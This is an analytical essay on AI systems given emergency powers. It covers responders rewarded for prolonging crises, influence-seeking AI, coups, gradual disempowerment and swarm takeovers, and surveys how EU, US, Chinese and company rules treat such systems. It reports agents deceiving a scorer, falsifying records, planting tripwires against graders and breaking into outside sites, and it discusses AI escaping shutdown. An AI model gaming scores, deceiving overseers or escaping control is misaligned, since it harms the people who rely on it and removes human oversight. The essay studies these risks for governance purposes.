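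This path assumes that each responder mistakes the other's defence for an attack, and that both act faster than people can telephone each other. It is most likely to fail at the loop, because a cap or a short pause on either side can break it. A five-second pause was enough in the 2010 flash crash, but the exchange had the authority to impose it on every trader, and nobody may have that authority over the responders of separate organisations. The exchanges also cancelled over 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, whereas a hospital could not undo the harm to patients if its ambulances went to the wrong place for an hour. More capable agents might explain themselves to each other and calm the situation, or they might escalate, as language models often did in simulated nuclear crises.

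### A responder that gains from the emergency

A misaligned system pursues aims that differ from what its owners want. It does not have to want power to prolong an emergency, because a badly chosen score is enough. Suppose that the responder loses 100 points if a server becomes infected again and gains 1 point for reconnecting it. If the chance of reinfection is 2%, reconnecting the server has an expected score of

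1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1

The responder will keep the server isolated because its score leaves out most of the benefit of ending the emergency. If having patient records back is worth 5 points to the hospital, reconnecting the server has an expected gain of 3 points and is the better choice. A responder scored this way will find reasons to prolong the emergency.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) expects machine learning to widen the gap between what is easy to measure and what people care about. Law enforcement, for example, might reduce complaints by suppressing them. An AI responder scored on how many threats it contains could similarly exaggerate minor faults or provoke ones it knows how to contain. Operators can correct the score when they notice this, but Christiano fears that systems will eventually become too complex for people to do so.

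He also describes a more dangerous kind of system, one that seeks influence for itself. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and this system will score well because people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. Tests cannot easily distinguish it from a system that simply does its job, because both behave well during tests. The influence-seeking system behaves differently once good behaviour no longer brings it more influence.

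Christiano thinks this point would come when people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, which he calls a correlated automation failure. He expects such a failure during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few systems fail in response to the shock, which makes the shock larger and pushes other systems into conditions outside their training. Frightened people then make mistakes too. Systems that had been cooperating to gain influence now do better by controlling the aftermath. An AI emergency responder would have its widest powers at that moment.

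Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Developers train models in small steps, so they might establish good behaviour before a model is sophisticated enough to fake it. He also thinks any precise version of the catastrophe is very unlikely.

The July 2026 intrusion supports part of the argument. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive a scorer and falsified some of their records. According to War on the Rocks, some also planted hidden tripwires to detect a supposed grader, although they understood that this could end their runs. The article cautions against interpreting this as loyalty or fear of death, and explains that a system that expects a grade may conceal a shortcut without malice. The intrusion is therefore evidence that pressure to score well can produce concealment, but much weaker evidence of a lasting desire for influence, since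 most of what the agents did served the tests they were taking.

A responder that exaggerates an emergency has to control what people know, and this is the step where it is most likely to fail. Suppose the duty manager thinks there is a 20% chance that malware is still spreading, and the responder reports that it is. An honest responder would report this 95% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false, so she should raise her estimate to about 83%. Now suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the responder exaggerates, in which case it would report danger 95% of the time whether or not the malware was spreading. The average false-report rate rises from 5% to 14%, and her estimate should rise only to about 63%. If she were sure that the responder exaggerates, her estimate should stay at 20%.

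She then needs evidence from another source, perhaps a technician who examines a server directly. A responder that also runs the sensors, telephones and technicians' schedules could mislead her much more easily than one that only sends commands to servers.

### Seizing power through the responder

Emergency control may also be dangerous when the system does exactly what its controllers ask. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a government. Past coup leaders needed soldiers to follow them and officials to keep the country running. If AI systems can do that work, coup leaders would need far fewer people to cooperate, and fewer people would know enough to expose the plan.

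Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would make such a coup easier. Leaders could deploy AI workers that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone could train a model with a secret loyalty that survives when other organisations, including the armed forces, adopt the model. A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

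A leader could combine these with an emergency system by first persuading several ministries to connect their services to one responder, which is reasonable because they need to coordinate. She keeps the right to declare an emergency and appoints the people who can change the responder's instructions. A real cyberattack then gives her a reason to declare one. The responder blocks opposition accounts as security risks, sends police to the wrong addresses and delays the legislature's messages. Each measure looks like a mistake or a precaution until her group controls enough of the state that other officials comply out of fear.

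South Korea's brief period of martial law in December 2024 showed how much emergency control depends on people. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Staff and protesters obstructed them, and some soldiers were visibly reluctant to use force. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members present voted to demand its end. Yoon lifted martial law before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. If software had locked the building and switched off the members' phones, the members might not have reached the chamber in time.

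The coup scenario assumes that one group can command the system without effective checks, that the system follows illegal orders, and that controlling services gives the group control over people. The last assumption is the weakest for a regional responder. Controlling power lines and ambulances gives the group a lot of leverage, but police and soldiers can still arrest its members. The danger grows if the same system also directs autonomous weapons or police drones.

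A group that uses an emergency-response AI to carry out a coup also has to trust it. If the group's leader cannot check the AI's plans, the AI may keep the powers she asked it to seize, and people could lose control of it. A well-designed system might refuse to help with a coup, but its developer would then have to decide in advance which orders count as one, and a real emergency may require unusual orders that resemble a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* makes an argument about future systems. No group is known to have used AI to carry out a coup, and coups without AI are evidence only that leaders look for ways to rely on fewer people.

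### What constitutions do about emergency powers

Governments had to grant temporary powers long before AI. In the early and middle Roman Republic, a consul could name a dictator to deal with a war or another crisis. The dictator had a specific task and served for at most six months. This meant that one official invoked the emergency powers and another used them, and that the powers ended by a known date even if the dictator disagreed.

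The Romans stopped appointing such dictators after 202 BC. In 82 BC, Sulla revived the office after winning a civil war, but without its six-month limit, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. The limit had worked as long as other officials and the army would have refused to obey a dictator who overstayed, but it could not restrain a general whose soldiers were loyal to him.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt opened *Political Theology* (1922) with the claim that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. He argued that no law can describe every emergency in advance, so somebody has to decide when the normal rules stop applying, and that person holds the highest power in the state. Schmitt used his theory to argue against liberal limits on government, and he joined the Nazi Party in 1933. The decree suspending civil liberties after the Reichstag fire in February 1933 stayed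 in force until the regime fell in 1945.

Schmitt's observation matters for an AI responder even if one rejects his politics. A contract might give the responder its powers when a "serious cyberattack" occurs. If the responder classifies the attack, it decides on the exception, whatever title the contract gives the duty manager. But Schmitt exaggerates in treating this as a single decision by a single authority. The Romans divided the decisions among several officials, and most modern constitutions let a legislature or a court end an emergency that a president has declared.

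After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman tried to design limits that would survive a frightened public. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he proposed that the executive could act alone for only a week or two, until the legislature can vote. A simple majority could then approve two months of emergency powers. Each renewal would need more support:

| Vote | Share needed | Votes in a 300-member assembly | Members who can end it |
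|---|---|---|---|
| First two months | Over 50% | 151 | 150 |
| Next two months | 60% | 180 | 121 |
| Next two months | 70% | 210 | 91 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 240 | 61 |

Under this scheme, a government needs the consent of a substantial part of the opposition to continue an emergency beyond six months. The emergency also ends if nobody acts, so whoever holds the powers loses them if the vote is delayed. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which a simple majority can extend an emergency once and further extensions need 60%. Requiring rising majorities would not stop a popular government from repeatedly renewing an emergency, and it works only if the government obeys the vote.

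Some of these limits suit software better than people, and others depend on the office-holder being human:

| Safeguard | Why it works on people | With an AI responder |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Others stop obeying when the term ends | Its access can expire automatically, if it cannot renew the access itself |
| A separate person declares the emergency | That person can judge the danger | Works only if the person has information from outside the responder |
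| Rising majorities | Legislators can see whether the danger has passed | They may depend on the responder's reports |
| Removal from office | A successor can do the job | Fails if nobody else can run the services |
| Trial and punishment | The office-holder fears prison and disgrace | Cannot deter the system, but may deter its owners |
| Refusal by subordinates | Soldiers and officials can disobey | Disappears where software carries out the orders |

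Trial and punishment assume the most about the office-holder, because they rely on her caring what happens to her after she leaves office. A president who considers extending an emergency illegally has reason to fear later punishment even when nobody is watching her. An AI responder has no life after office to protect, so it lacks this reason for restraint. Removal assumes less, and an operator can switch off a responder more easily than a court can remove a president, at least while people can still do the responder's job.

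### When nobody can take over

Control can become permanent without anyone refusing to give it up. In the region, the responder might handle every incident well for a year. The power company then stops training engineers to run the grid by hand because it seems wasteful. The hospitals close their night desk, and suppliers stop selling equipment with manual controls. When a new manager later wants to end the responder's emergency authority, she finds that doing so would cause a blackout within hours.

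Suppose the power company has 20 engineers who can restart the grid by hand and needs eight of them to do it. If 15% leave each year and the company replaces none, it will have about nine after five years and between seven and eight after six. During the sixth year, the responder becomes permanent because too few engineers remain to replace it, even though no one chose that outcome. The company may not notice the loss until a failure, because Bainbridge's problem of fading skills also affects the engineers who remain.

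Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well partly because these systems need people to work, pay taxes, enforce laws and buy things. AI that does such work better or more cheaply removes that need. Voting and other formal controls may remain but become much less effective, because officials no longer depend on voters' cooperation.

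Kulveit and colleagues use the "rentier state", which gets most of its income from resources such as oil, as an example of a state that depends less on its citizens. A government that does not need its citizens' taxes has less reason to give them a say. They expect something similar if AI companies produce most of a state's revenue. Police and soldiers can stop a coup by refusing orders, but Kulveit and colleagues add that a government with automated forces need not worry about refusal.

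In the milder outcome they describe, people stay rich but lose influence over the economy and the state. In the more extreme one, people can no longer secure food, energy or other necessities. Competition makes both more likely, because a company or country that insists on human decisions falls behind rivals that do not. Influence over one system also helps to change the others. For example, an AI company can use its profits to shape regulation.

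A single emergency system could contribute to this process. A government that has just survived a cyberattack has a good reason to automate its defences, which gives a rival government a reason to do the same. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an accumulation of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. On this view, slow dependence and sudden collapse are parts of one process, because years of dependence remove the backups that would be needed in the next attack.

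Leaders might discover the problem only when they try to act. Christiano imagines military commanders who issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. They panic and order a strong response, but that order has to pass through the same systems. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he suggests that AI may also take over the work of understanding a field well enough to deploy AI in it. The organisation would then lose the people who could explain what it had built, as well as those who could do the work by hand.

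This path assumes that AI gets good enough to replace people in nearly all important work, that competition keeps organisations from holding back, and that nobody reverses the trend in time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls, people keep many of their roles. Kulveit and colleagues offer historical parallels and economic reasoning, but no measurement showing that AI has already made a government less responsive.

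The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people could not coordinate to stop the process. Societies already keep expensive backups they hope not to need, including armies, fire brigades and vaccine stocks. A power company can keep eight engineers' skills current for far less than a long blackout would cost. Keeping backups becomes much harder if every bank, hospital and water company needs them at once and each has competitors that save money by going without.

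### Could a swarm take over the internet?

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of uncontrolled AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that obey an attacker. Amodei estimated the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026). $200 billion would be about 37 times the estimated cost of the CrowdStrike failure to large American companies.

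The agents in the July Hugging Face intrusion did little economic damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similarly poor alignment could have caused a catastrophe. He also does not see the intrusion as one company's failure. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes him as writing that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

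Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, disagrees that the agents went rogue. He told the Associated Press that they "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the sandboxes' security was extremely lax. He thinks they communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, attributed the intrusion to negligence rather than to a super-capable AI going rogue.

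The record of events in July supports both of them on the cause. OpenAI had removed safeguards, let tests resume after warnings, and trained its models to work together. Better security would very probably have prevented the intrusion, which can be explained without assuming that an AI had a secret plan.

Even if Misra's explanation is right, a stronger swarm could still be dangerous. If ordinary training can lead hundreds of agents to attack a company without being asked, a more capable model trained in the same way may do more damage while still doing what it was trained to do. Negligence is also common. Boston 25 News notes that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their software. An internet takeover would exploit their lax security as well as the AI developer's.

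Amodei's claim that the problem is widespread has mixed support. Franzen reports that researchers found at least ten more websites that OpenAI agents had used for unauthorised messages. According to Reuters, OpenAI agents had also targeted RubyGems, a public store of software packages, about two months before Hugging Face disclosed its breach, and researchers attributed hundreds of harmful packages to them. Such an attack is especially worrying because many companies may install the same package, which would spread one error or piece of malware to all of them. However, all of these cases involve one developer, OpenAI. According to AgenPress' *L'Intelligenza Artificiale potrebbe controllare Internet in 6-12 mesi* (2026), Anthropic's models reached the real internet because of misconfigured security tests, and the company states that these incidents involved single agents that did not coordinate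 with each other. The Anthropic incidents are evidence that a second developer failed to isolate its tests, but not that its agents form swarms.

To take over the internet, AI agents would also have to do much more than the July agents did. They would have to break into a huge number of different systems, keep control while defenders repair them, and keep the AI models running. The July agents quickly broke into one company, Hugging Face, but it soon locked them out, and OpenAI could shut down the computers they ran on. The evidence that AI agents can keep control of systems is therefore far weaker than the evidence that they can break in.

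John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks a takeover is unlikely soon because today's most capable models need massive data centres, and there are few of those. This is a strong objection to a swarm that copies itself onto ordinary computers, but a weaker one to a botnet, whose hijacked machines need only run small pieces of malware that take instructions from a model elsewhere. The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers from 2008 onwards without any AI. Defenders could still cut off the data centre running the model, if they can find it.

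Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, describes how an AI system might move to a cloud provider's hardware and either pay for the service or run at other customers' expense without their knowledge. Its developer could then no longer switch it off. This is possible in principle, but a swarm large enough to manage a worldwide botnet would need a lot of specialised hardware, and its bills and electricity use might attract attention. The AP story cites no case of a leading model copying itself to outside hardware and continuing to run after its owner tried to stop it.

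Part of the disagreement concerns what kind of technology AI is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) distinguishes people who see AI as a powerful but manageable technology from those who expect increasingly autonomous systems that may escape human control. Misra and Guerrero-Saade's diagnosis fits the first view and Amodei's warning fits the second. The Federation does not choose between them, though it warns that AI can shorten the time available for a response and make failures harder to fix even if it remains an ordinary technology. (Aguirre's institute funded that work.)

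Amodei knows more than his critics about unreleased models, but outsiders cannot easily check his claim for the same reason, and the July intrusion alone cannot support a deadline of 6 to 12 months. If no takeover happens by September 2027, he could still have been right, because he warned about what a swarm could do, and a swarm capable of a takeover might never attempt one. A better test would put a new model's agents in a sealed copy of several organisations' networks, with defenders who fight back, and measure how long the agents keep control after the defenders discover them.

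## Why do governance frameworks treat these powers as high-risk?

Governance frameworks treat these powers as high-risk because a mistake could harm many people, spread before anyone can react, and be impossible to undo. The main AI laws and company policies have no single category for a system that coordinates many machines, plans for a whole network of institutions, and responds to crises on its own. They apply stricter rules depending on the sector a system works in, what its model can do, what it has access to, or how independently of people it acts. The region's AI responder could therefore fall under several sets of rules that still don't cover some of its riskiest actions.

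### Emergency services and infrastructure in the EU

The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk because of their sector. Point 2 covers AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in running road traffic or "critical digital infrastructure", or "in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity". Point 5(d) covers systems that "evaluate and classify emergency calls" and systems that dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or "establish priority in the dispatching of" these services. It also covers systems that sort emergency patients by urgency (triage).

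High-risk systems remain legal. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, a guide from the European emergency number association, explains that they have to meet specific requirements. For an emergency responder, the most important is human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of its online edition of the Act, developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

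- understand its abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state".

None of this requires a person to approve each action. The region's responder could isolate a server on its own and still comply, provided staff can understand, reverse and stop what it does. The "safe state" requirement may be the hardest to meet, because a stop button that cuts power to the responder's computers would not be enough if the electricity grid became unstable without the responder.

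The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Article 14 has no similar rule for cutting off a district's electricity. One reason might be that people may die if a second check delays the response to a blackout, whereas checking a face match again usually only takes more time.

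Other articles require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and require developers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is longer than the 83 days between the Medicare breach in Australia and OpenAI's email about it, but the logs could still be gone if an inquiry starts late.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July to simplify the AI rules, delayed them. The rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Dispatch centres and power companies therefore have 16 more months to install such systems without meeting these requirements.

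### High-impact AI in US agencies

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that certain listed uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of emergency services and electrical grids. Agencies have to test such systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, and provide human oversight and a fail-safe where practicable.

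The memorandum lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. This could help an agency that urgently needs an untested flood model, but it could also become a routine excuse for skipping requirements, because almost any delay looks unacceptable during an emergency. The rules bind only federal agencies, not private power companies or city ambulance services, and they exclude national security systems.

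### Dangerous capabilities

Some rules apply to a model before anyone has decided where to use it. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares this code with Chinese and American rules. The code singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

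Under the code, developers sort models into tiers by measurable capabilities, with at least one tier above anything that exists today. They also estimate when they might build a model that exceeds their highest tier, which gives the authorities time to prepare. Developers have two days to report that a model has caused a "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure", and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

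An appendix to the code also lists colluding with other AI systems, and failing to coordinate with them, among the tendencies that developers should consider as possible sources of risk. The code does not treat coordination among AI systems as a separate risk category.

Two American states have similar laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Developers must also report an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act requires a comparable plan and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

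Companies set thresholds of this kind before these laws existed. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels as variations on one approach. The developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and must add safeguards if the model crosses a threshold. Mengesha credits the policies with firm commitments to halt or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. Anthropic has since weakened its commitment by dropping, in a February 2026 revision, its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate.

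OpenAI and Google DeepMind organise their thresholds by type of danger. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also covered manipulation and models that might undermine human control. Neither framework had a separate threshold for coordination among agents, although a cyber threshold may cover some of the same danger.

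Tests of single agents can easily miss what a group can do. Suppose one agent has a 0.3% chance of breaking into a well-defended company. A developer that runs the test 50 times has an 86% chance of seeing no successes (0.997^50). But if 700 agents try independently, the chance that at least one gets in is about 88%. A developer that plans to run hundreds of agents together therefore needs to test them together.

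### Access and independence

Many experts doubt that capability tests are good enough to be the main basis for rules. *The Loss of Control Playbook* argues that a capability-based approach is not yet mature enough for systematic governance, and starts instead with the context in which a system would be deployed. An organisation first decides whether that context is high-stakes, as critical infrastructure, the military and AI research are. It then examines whether a failure could cascade through connected systems, which connections the task needs, and everything each connection would allow the system to do.

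The playbook also distinguishes degrees of loss of control and recommends different legal duties for each. They range from a minor "deviation", through "bounded" events that people can contain only with difficulty, to human extinction. A responder wrongly isolating ten office computers for an hour is a deviation, while cutting off power and hospitals across several regions could be a bounded loss of control.

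Singapore's approach is closer to a checklist of the powers themselves. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents a framework from the government's technology agency and a Singapore university. It uses "capability" to mean an action that a system can carry out on its own with the tools it has, so capability depends more on access and independence than on test scores. The listed capabilities include planning, assigning work to other agents, and changing the settings of computer systems. An orchestrator that manages many hosts would have all three.

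Under this framework, systems with more capabilities need stricter controls, particularly if those capabilities have a significant impact. Impact can matter more than the number of capabilities. For example, a program that can only disconnect power lines may be far more dangerous than an office assistant that can browse the web, write documents, send emails and book flights.

Khoo and colleagues connect each risk to a part of the system, a way that part can fail, and the resulting harm. In one of their examples, an agent that manages files overwhelms a database with repeated queries. For the regional responder, an entry might read: "Because of a wrong diagnosis, the system changes settings in a way that takes healthy hospital servers offline." The hospital group could then match this risk with a control, such as a limit on how many servers may go offline at once.

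Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. They warn that interactions between different organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. An agent that is safe within the power company may therefore need new controls when it starts dealing with the hospital group's agents. They identify who can act on each risk and which risks nobody can act on, but leave the choice of policy to governments.

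China combines several of these approaches. According to Zhang and colleagues, its AI Safety Governance Framework grades risks by a system's use, scale and level of intelligence. The September 2025 update made preventing loss of control a principle, but the framework is not binding. Separate guidelines for generative AI services sort security incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and set out what to do before, during and after an emergency. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

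The Chinese plans, like the capability thresholds in Europe and America, mostly treat AI as a possible cause of an emergency. Sector rules also cover AI that helps with the response. An AI system responding to emergencies across a region could both cause an emergency and help with the response in a single night, so its owners would need to follow both kinds of rule.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

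The strictest limits on AI independence concern nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use them.

The 2022 wording covers information critical to the decision, so it could limit an AI system that decides which missile warnings a president sees. The 2024 statement covers only the decision itself, which a president could formally make after an AI system had selected the evidence, ranked the options and left her two minutes to choose. Neither commitment is a treaty, and neither provides for inspections.

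| What leads to stricter rules | Example | Why it could cover the responder | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | EU AI Act | It dispatches ambulances or protects the power supply | A dangerous agent in an unlisted sector |
| Capability | EU code of practice, company policies | Its model can carry out serious cyberattacks | A less capable model that controls many machines |
| Access | *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Khoo and colleagues | It can change settings on many hosts | Connections that staff add after the review |
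| Independence | Nuclear commitments | It acts before a person approves | Human approval that has become a formality |

### The reasons they share

These frameworks use different triggers but address similar concerns. California's focus on catastrophes reflects concern about severity, and the reporting deadlines of 24 hours or a few days reflect concern about speed. The EU code applies the shortest deadline to irreversible damage to infrastructure. The playbook's questions about cascading failures and the Australian study's tiers both deal with harm that spreads between organisations.

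A system can be labelled high-risk even if it is unlikely to fail, because a rare failure can cause more harm on average than frequent small ones, as with the responder that takes down 1,000 servers once in ten years. Rare failures also give a system's owners little chance to learn. For example, a grid controller that fails on average once in 50 years has about an 82% chance of running for ten years without a failure (0.98^10). A dispatch service can improve its tool after each small error, but people have to find the grid controller's problems through tests, analysis and drills, because its first real failure could be a disaster. This is the best argument for strict rules before deployment, and it does not depend on AI having hostile aims.

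The evidence is stronger for some of these concerns than for others. Accidents like the CrowdStrike failure have already happened, but nobody has yet seen an AI system take over a region's services and resist removal. A legislator who doubts that such a takeover will happen still has good reason to regulate a system that can accidentally black out a city.

### Powers permitted separately

Classifications work best when each product has one purpose. The region's responder has several purposes, which the EU AI Act might treat quite differently if separate products served them.

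| Action | Probable status as a separate product |
|---|---|
| Shifting electricity to keep the supply safe | High-risk, if it is a safety component of the grid |
| Sending ambulances to another hospital | High-risk, as part of emergency dispatch |
| Isolating infected cloud machines | Probably not high-risk, if its only purpose is cybersecurity |
| Disconnecting a hospital's record server | Probably not high-risk for that reason alone |

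According to an explanatory passage in the Act, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of infrastructure. This makes sense for an ordinary virus scanner, which a hospital needs quickly and which rarely endangers anyone. But in the hypothetical case of the patient who died after a drug error, a security measure led to his death by taking his records offline.

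A responder sold as one product for all four tasks would count as high-risk because it dispatches ambulances, so the oversight rules would apply to the whole system. If the region instead buys four products and has an orchestrator direct them, two may fall outside the high-risk rules, and it is less clear that anyone has to assess the four together. This could give companies a reason to sell a dangerous system as separate products.

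The Act partly deals with this problem, because an organisation that gives a general-purpose AI system a high-risk purpose can become legally responsible as its provider. The region can't tell an ordinary office agent to direct ambulances and then avoid the rules by saying the developer intended it for writing emails. An orchestrator that influences dispatch through other tools, without anyone having officially assigned it to dispatch, is a harder case.

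The boundaries of the high-risk categories still need explaining. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out how to apply them. The public consultation on the draft ran until 23 June, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on how the draft treats infrastructure.

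Better definitions alone will not solve the problem, because the number of tool combinations grows so quickly. Five tools can form 26 groups of two or more, and ten can form 1,013. A regulator who approves each tool separately has not examined any of these groups. Most are harmless, but checking them all would be impractical.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related weakness in technical standards for managing AI risks, most of which predate general-purpose systems and assume a narrow use. Risk management usually begins by establishing what a system is for, who will use it and where its boundaries are. For an AI system that responds to emergencies across a region, those answers may change in one evening if an engineer connects it to the ambulance service.

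A sensible rule would require a new review whenever a system gains access to another essential service or another organisation's machines. The review could focus on what the system can now do that none of its parts could do before. In the region, reviewers might check whether a false malware alarm could now lead the system to take patient records offline and redirect electricity and ambulances within the same minute. This would take far less work than testing every possible combination.

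### The burden on useful tools

Sector rules can also be too broad. The Copenhagen cardiac arrest model only showed alerts to dispatchers, who could ignore them. Because such a tool evaluates emergency calls, it appears to be in the same category as a system that sends ambulances without human approval. A security agent that disconnects hospital servers on its own, however, may not count as high-risk.

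The AI Act reduces this mismatch in two ways. It requires oversight to be proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context, so an advisory tool should need less oversight than an autonomous one. Developers can also argue that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk because it performs only a narrow procedural task or preparatory work. A program that puts a caller's address into a standard format might qualify, but one that estimates the caller's chance of dying probably would not.

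Fixed costs may still favour large organisations. Suppose documenting and testing a dispatch tool costs €200,000. A national service that handles a million calls a year would pay 20 cents per call in the first year, and a rural service with 20,000 calls would pay €10. The rural service might decide against the tool, even though it has fewer ambulances and a greater need to send them to the right patients. Regulators could reduce this problem by letting small services share one assessment, as long as each checks how the tool performs on its own calls.

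Delaying a tool can also lead to deaths. If it would save four lives a year, a six-month assessment would mean two more deaths on average. The assessment is still worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of preventing a flaw that would kill 20 people. These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get before anyone uses the tool. The benefit may also be smaller than a tool's accuracy suggests. In the Danish trial, the cardiac arrest model was more accurate than dispatchers but did not clearly improve their decisions.

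The complaint that the rules are burdensome is therefore strongest for simple advisory tools with good evidence behind them, and much weaker for a system that can act across several services at once, where a flaw could do far more harm than a few months' delay. Classifying systems by both sector and how independently they act would separate these cases better than either criterion alone.

### Prevention without a coordinated response

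Most of these rules aim to prevent disasters. Mengesha argues that developers' policies neglect how organisations should coordinate when prevention fails. The policies set out what a company will do if its model crosses a threshold, but they have no clear plan for emergencies that involve several kinds of danger or several organisations. Mengesha's examples include a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biological laboratories, and a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but fails to improve itself, leaving it unclear how serious the danger is.

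Economic incentives help explain this gap. Suppose five companies could each spend €4 million on joint emergency preparations, and every euro spent reduced expected losses by 40 cents at each company. A company that spent €4 million would reduce its own expected losses by only €1.6 million, although the group's would fall by €8 million. Each company does better by letting the others pay, so none may prepare, even though all five would gain if everyone did.

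Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When they didn't know how much was needed, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. AI companies likewise disagree about how close the danger is and can't be sure what the others would do.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would all receive the same scenarios. Each would file a plan setting out what would make it act, what it would do and which resources it has set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts, and organisations that failed to act as promised could lose a financial bond.

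A hospital group might plan to move patient records to spare cloud machines if malware infects its servers. Its cloud provider might plan to stop infected customers from renting new machines. Both plans are reasonable, but together they leave the hospitals without records. A registry of emergency plans could reveal the conflict months before an attack, when the organisations still have time to agree on an exception.

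The registry is only a proposal. Companies might file vague plans to keep their freedom of action, and a detailed collection of emergency plans would be useful to an attacker, so Mengesha suggests restricting access to the filings. He also accepts that preventing the worst disasters is still more valuable than responding to them, but argues that extra effort may now achieve more in response than in prevention.

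A World Internet Conference assessment of 24 countries' public arrangements for governing advanced AI, as of August 2026, also supports his diagnosis. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for limiting permissions and controlling deployment. The same was true of reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment relied on public information, so it may have missed confidential emergency plans.

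OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts shows that a company can also improve its own response after an accident. But the rule covers OpenAI's staff and systems, so it would not guide a hospital or a cloud provider. The proposals by Zhang and colleagues focus on prevention and early warning, the first two of the four phases in Chinese emergency law. They recommend that China require developers to set capability thresholds and prepare safeguards in advance, but they do not cover response and recovery.

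*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, focuses on crisis response. It recommends that governments draft agreements before a crisis, define the conditions that trigger special powers, and give AI safety institutes a formal role in responding. It also recommends technical tools such as shutdown protocols and circuit breakers. The paper argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding agreements close to impossible in normal times, but that a crisis could briefly make them possible, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety rules.

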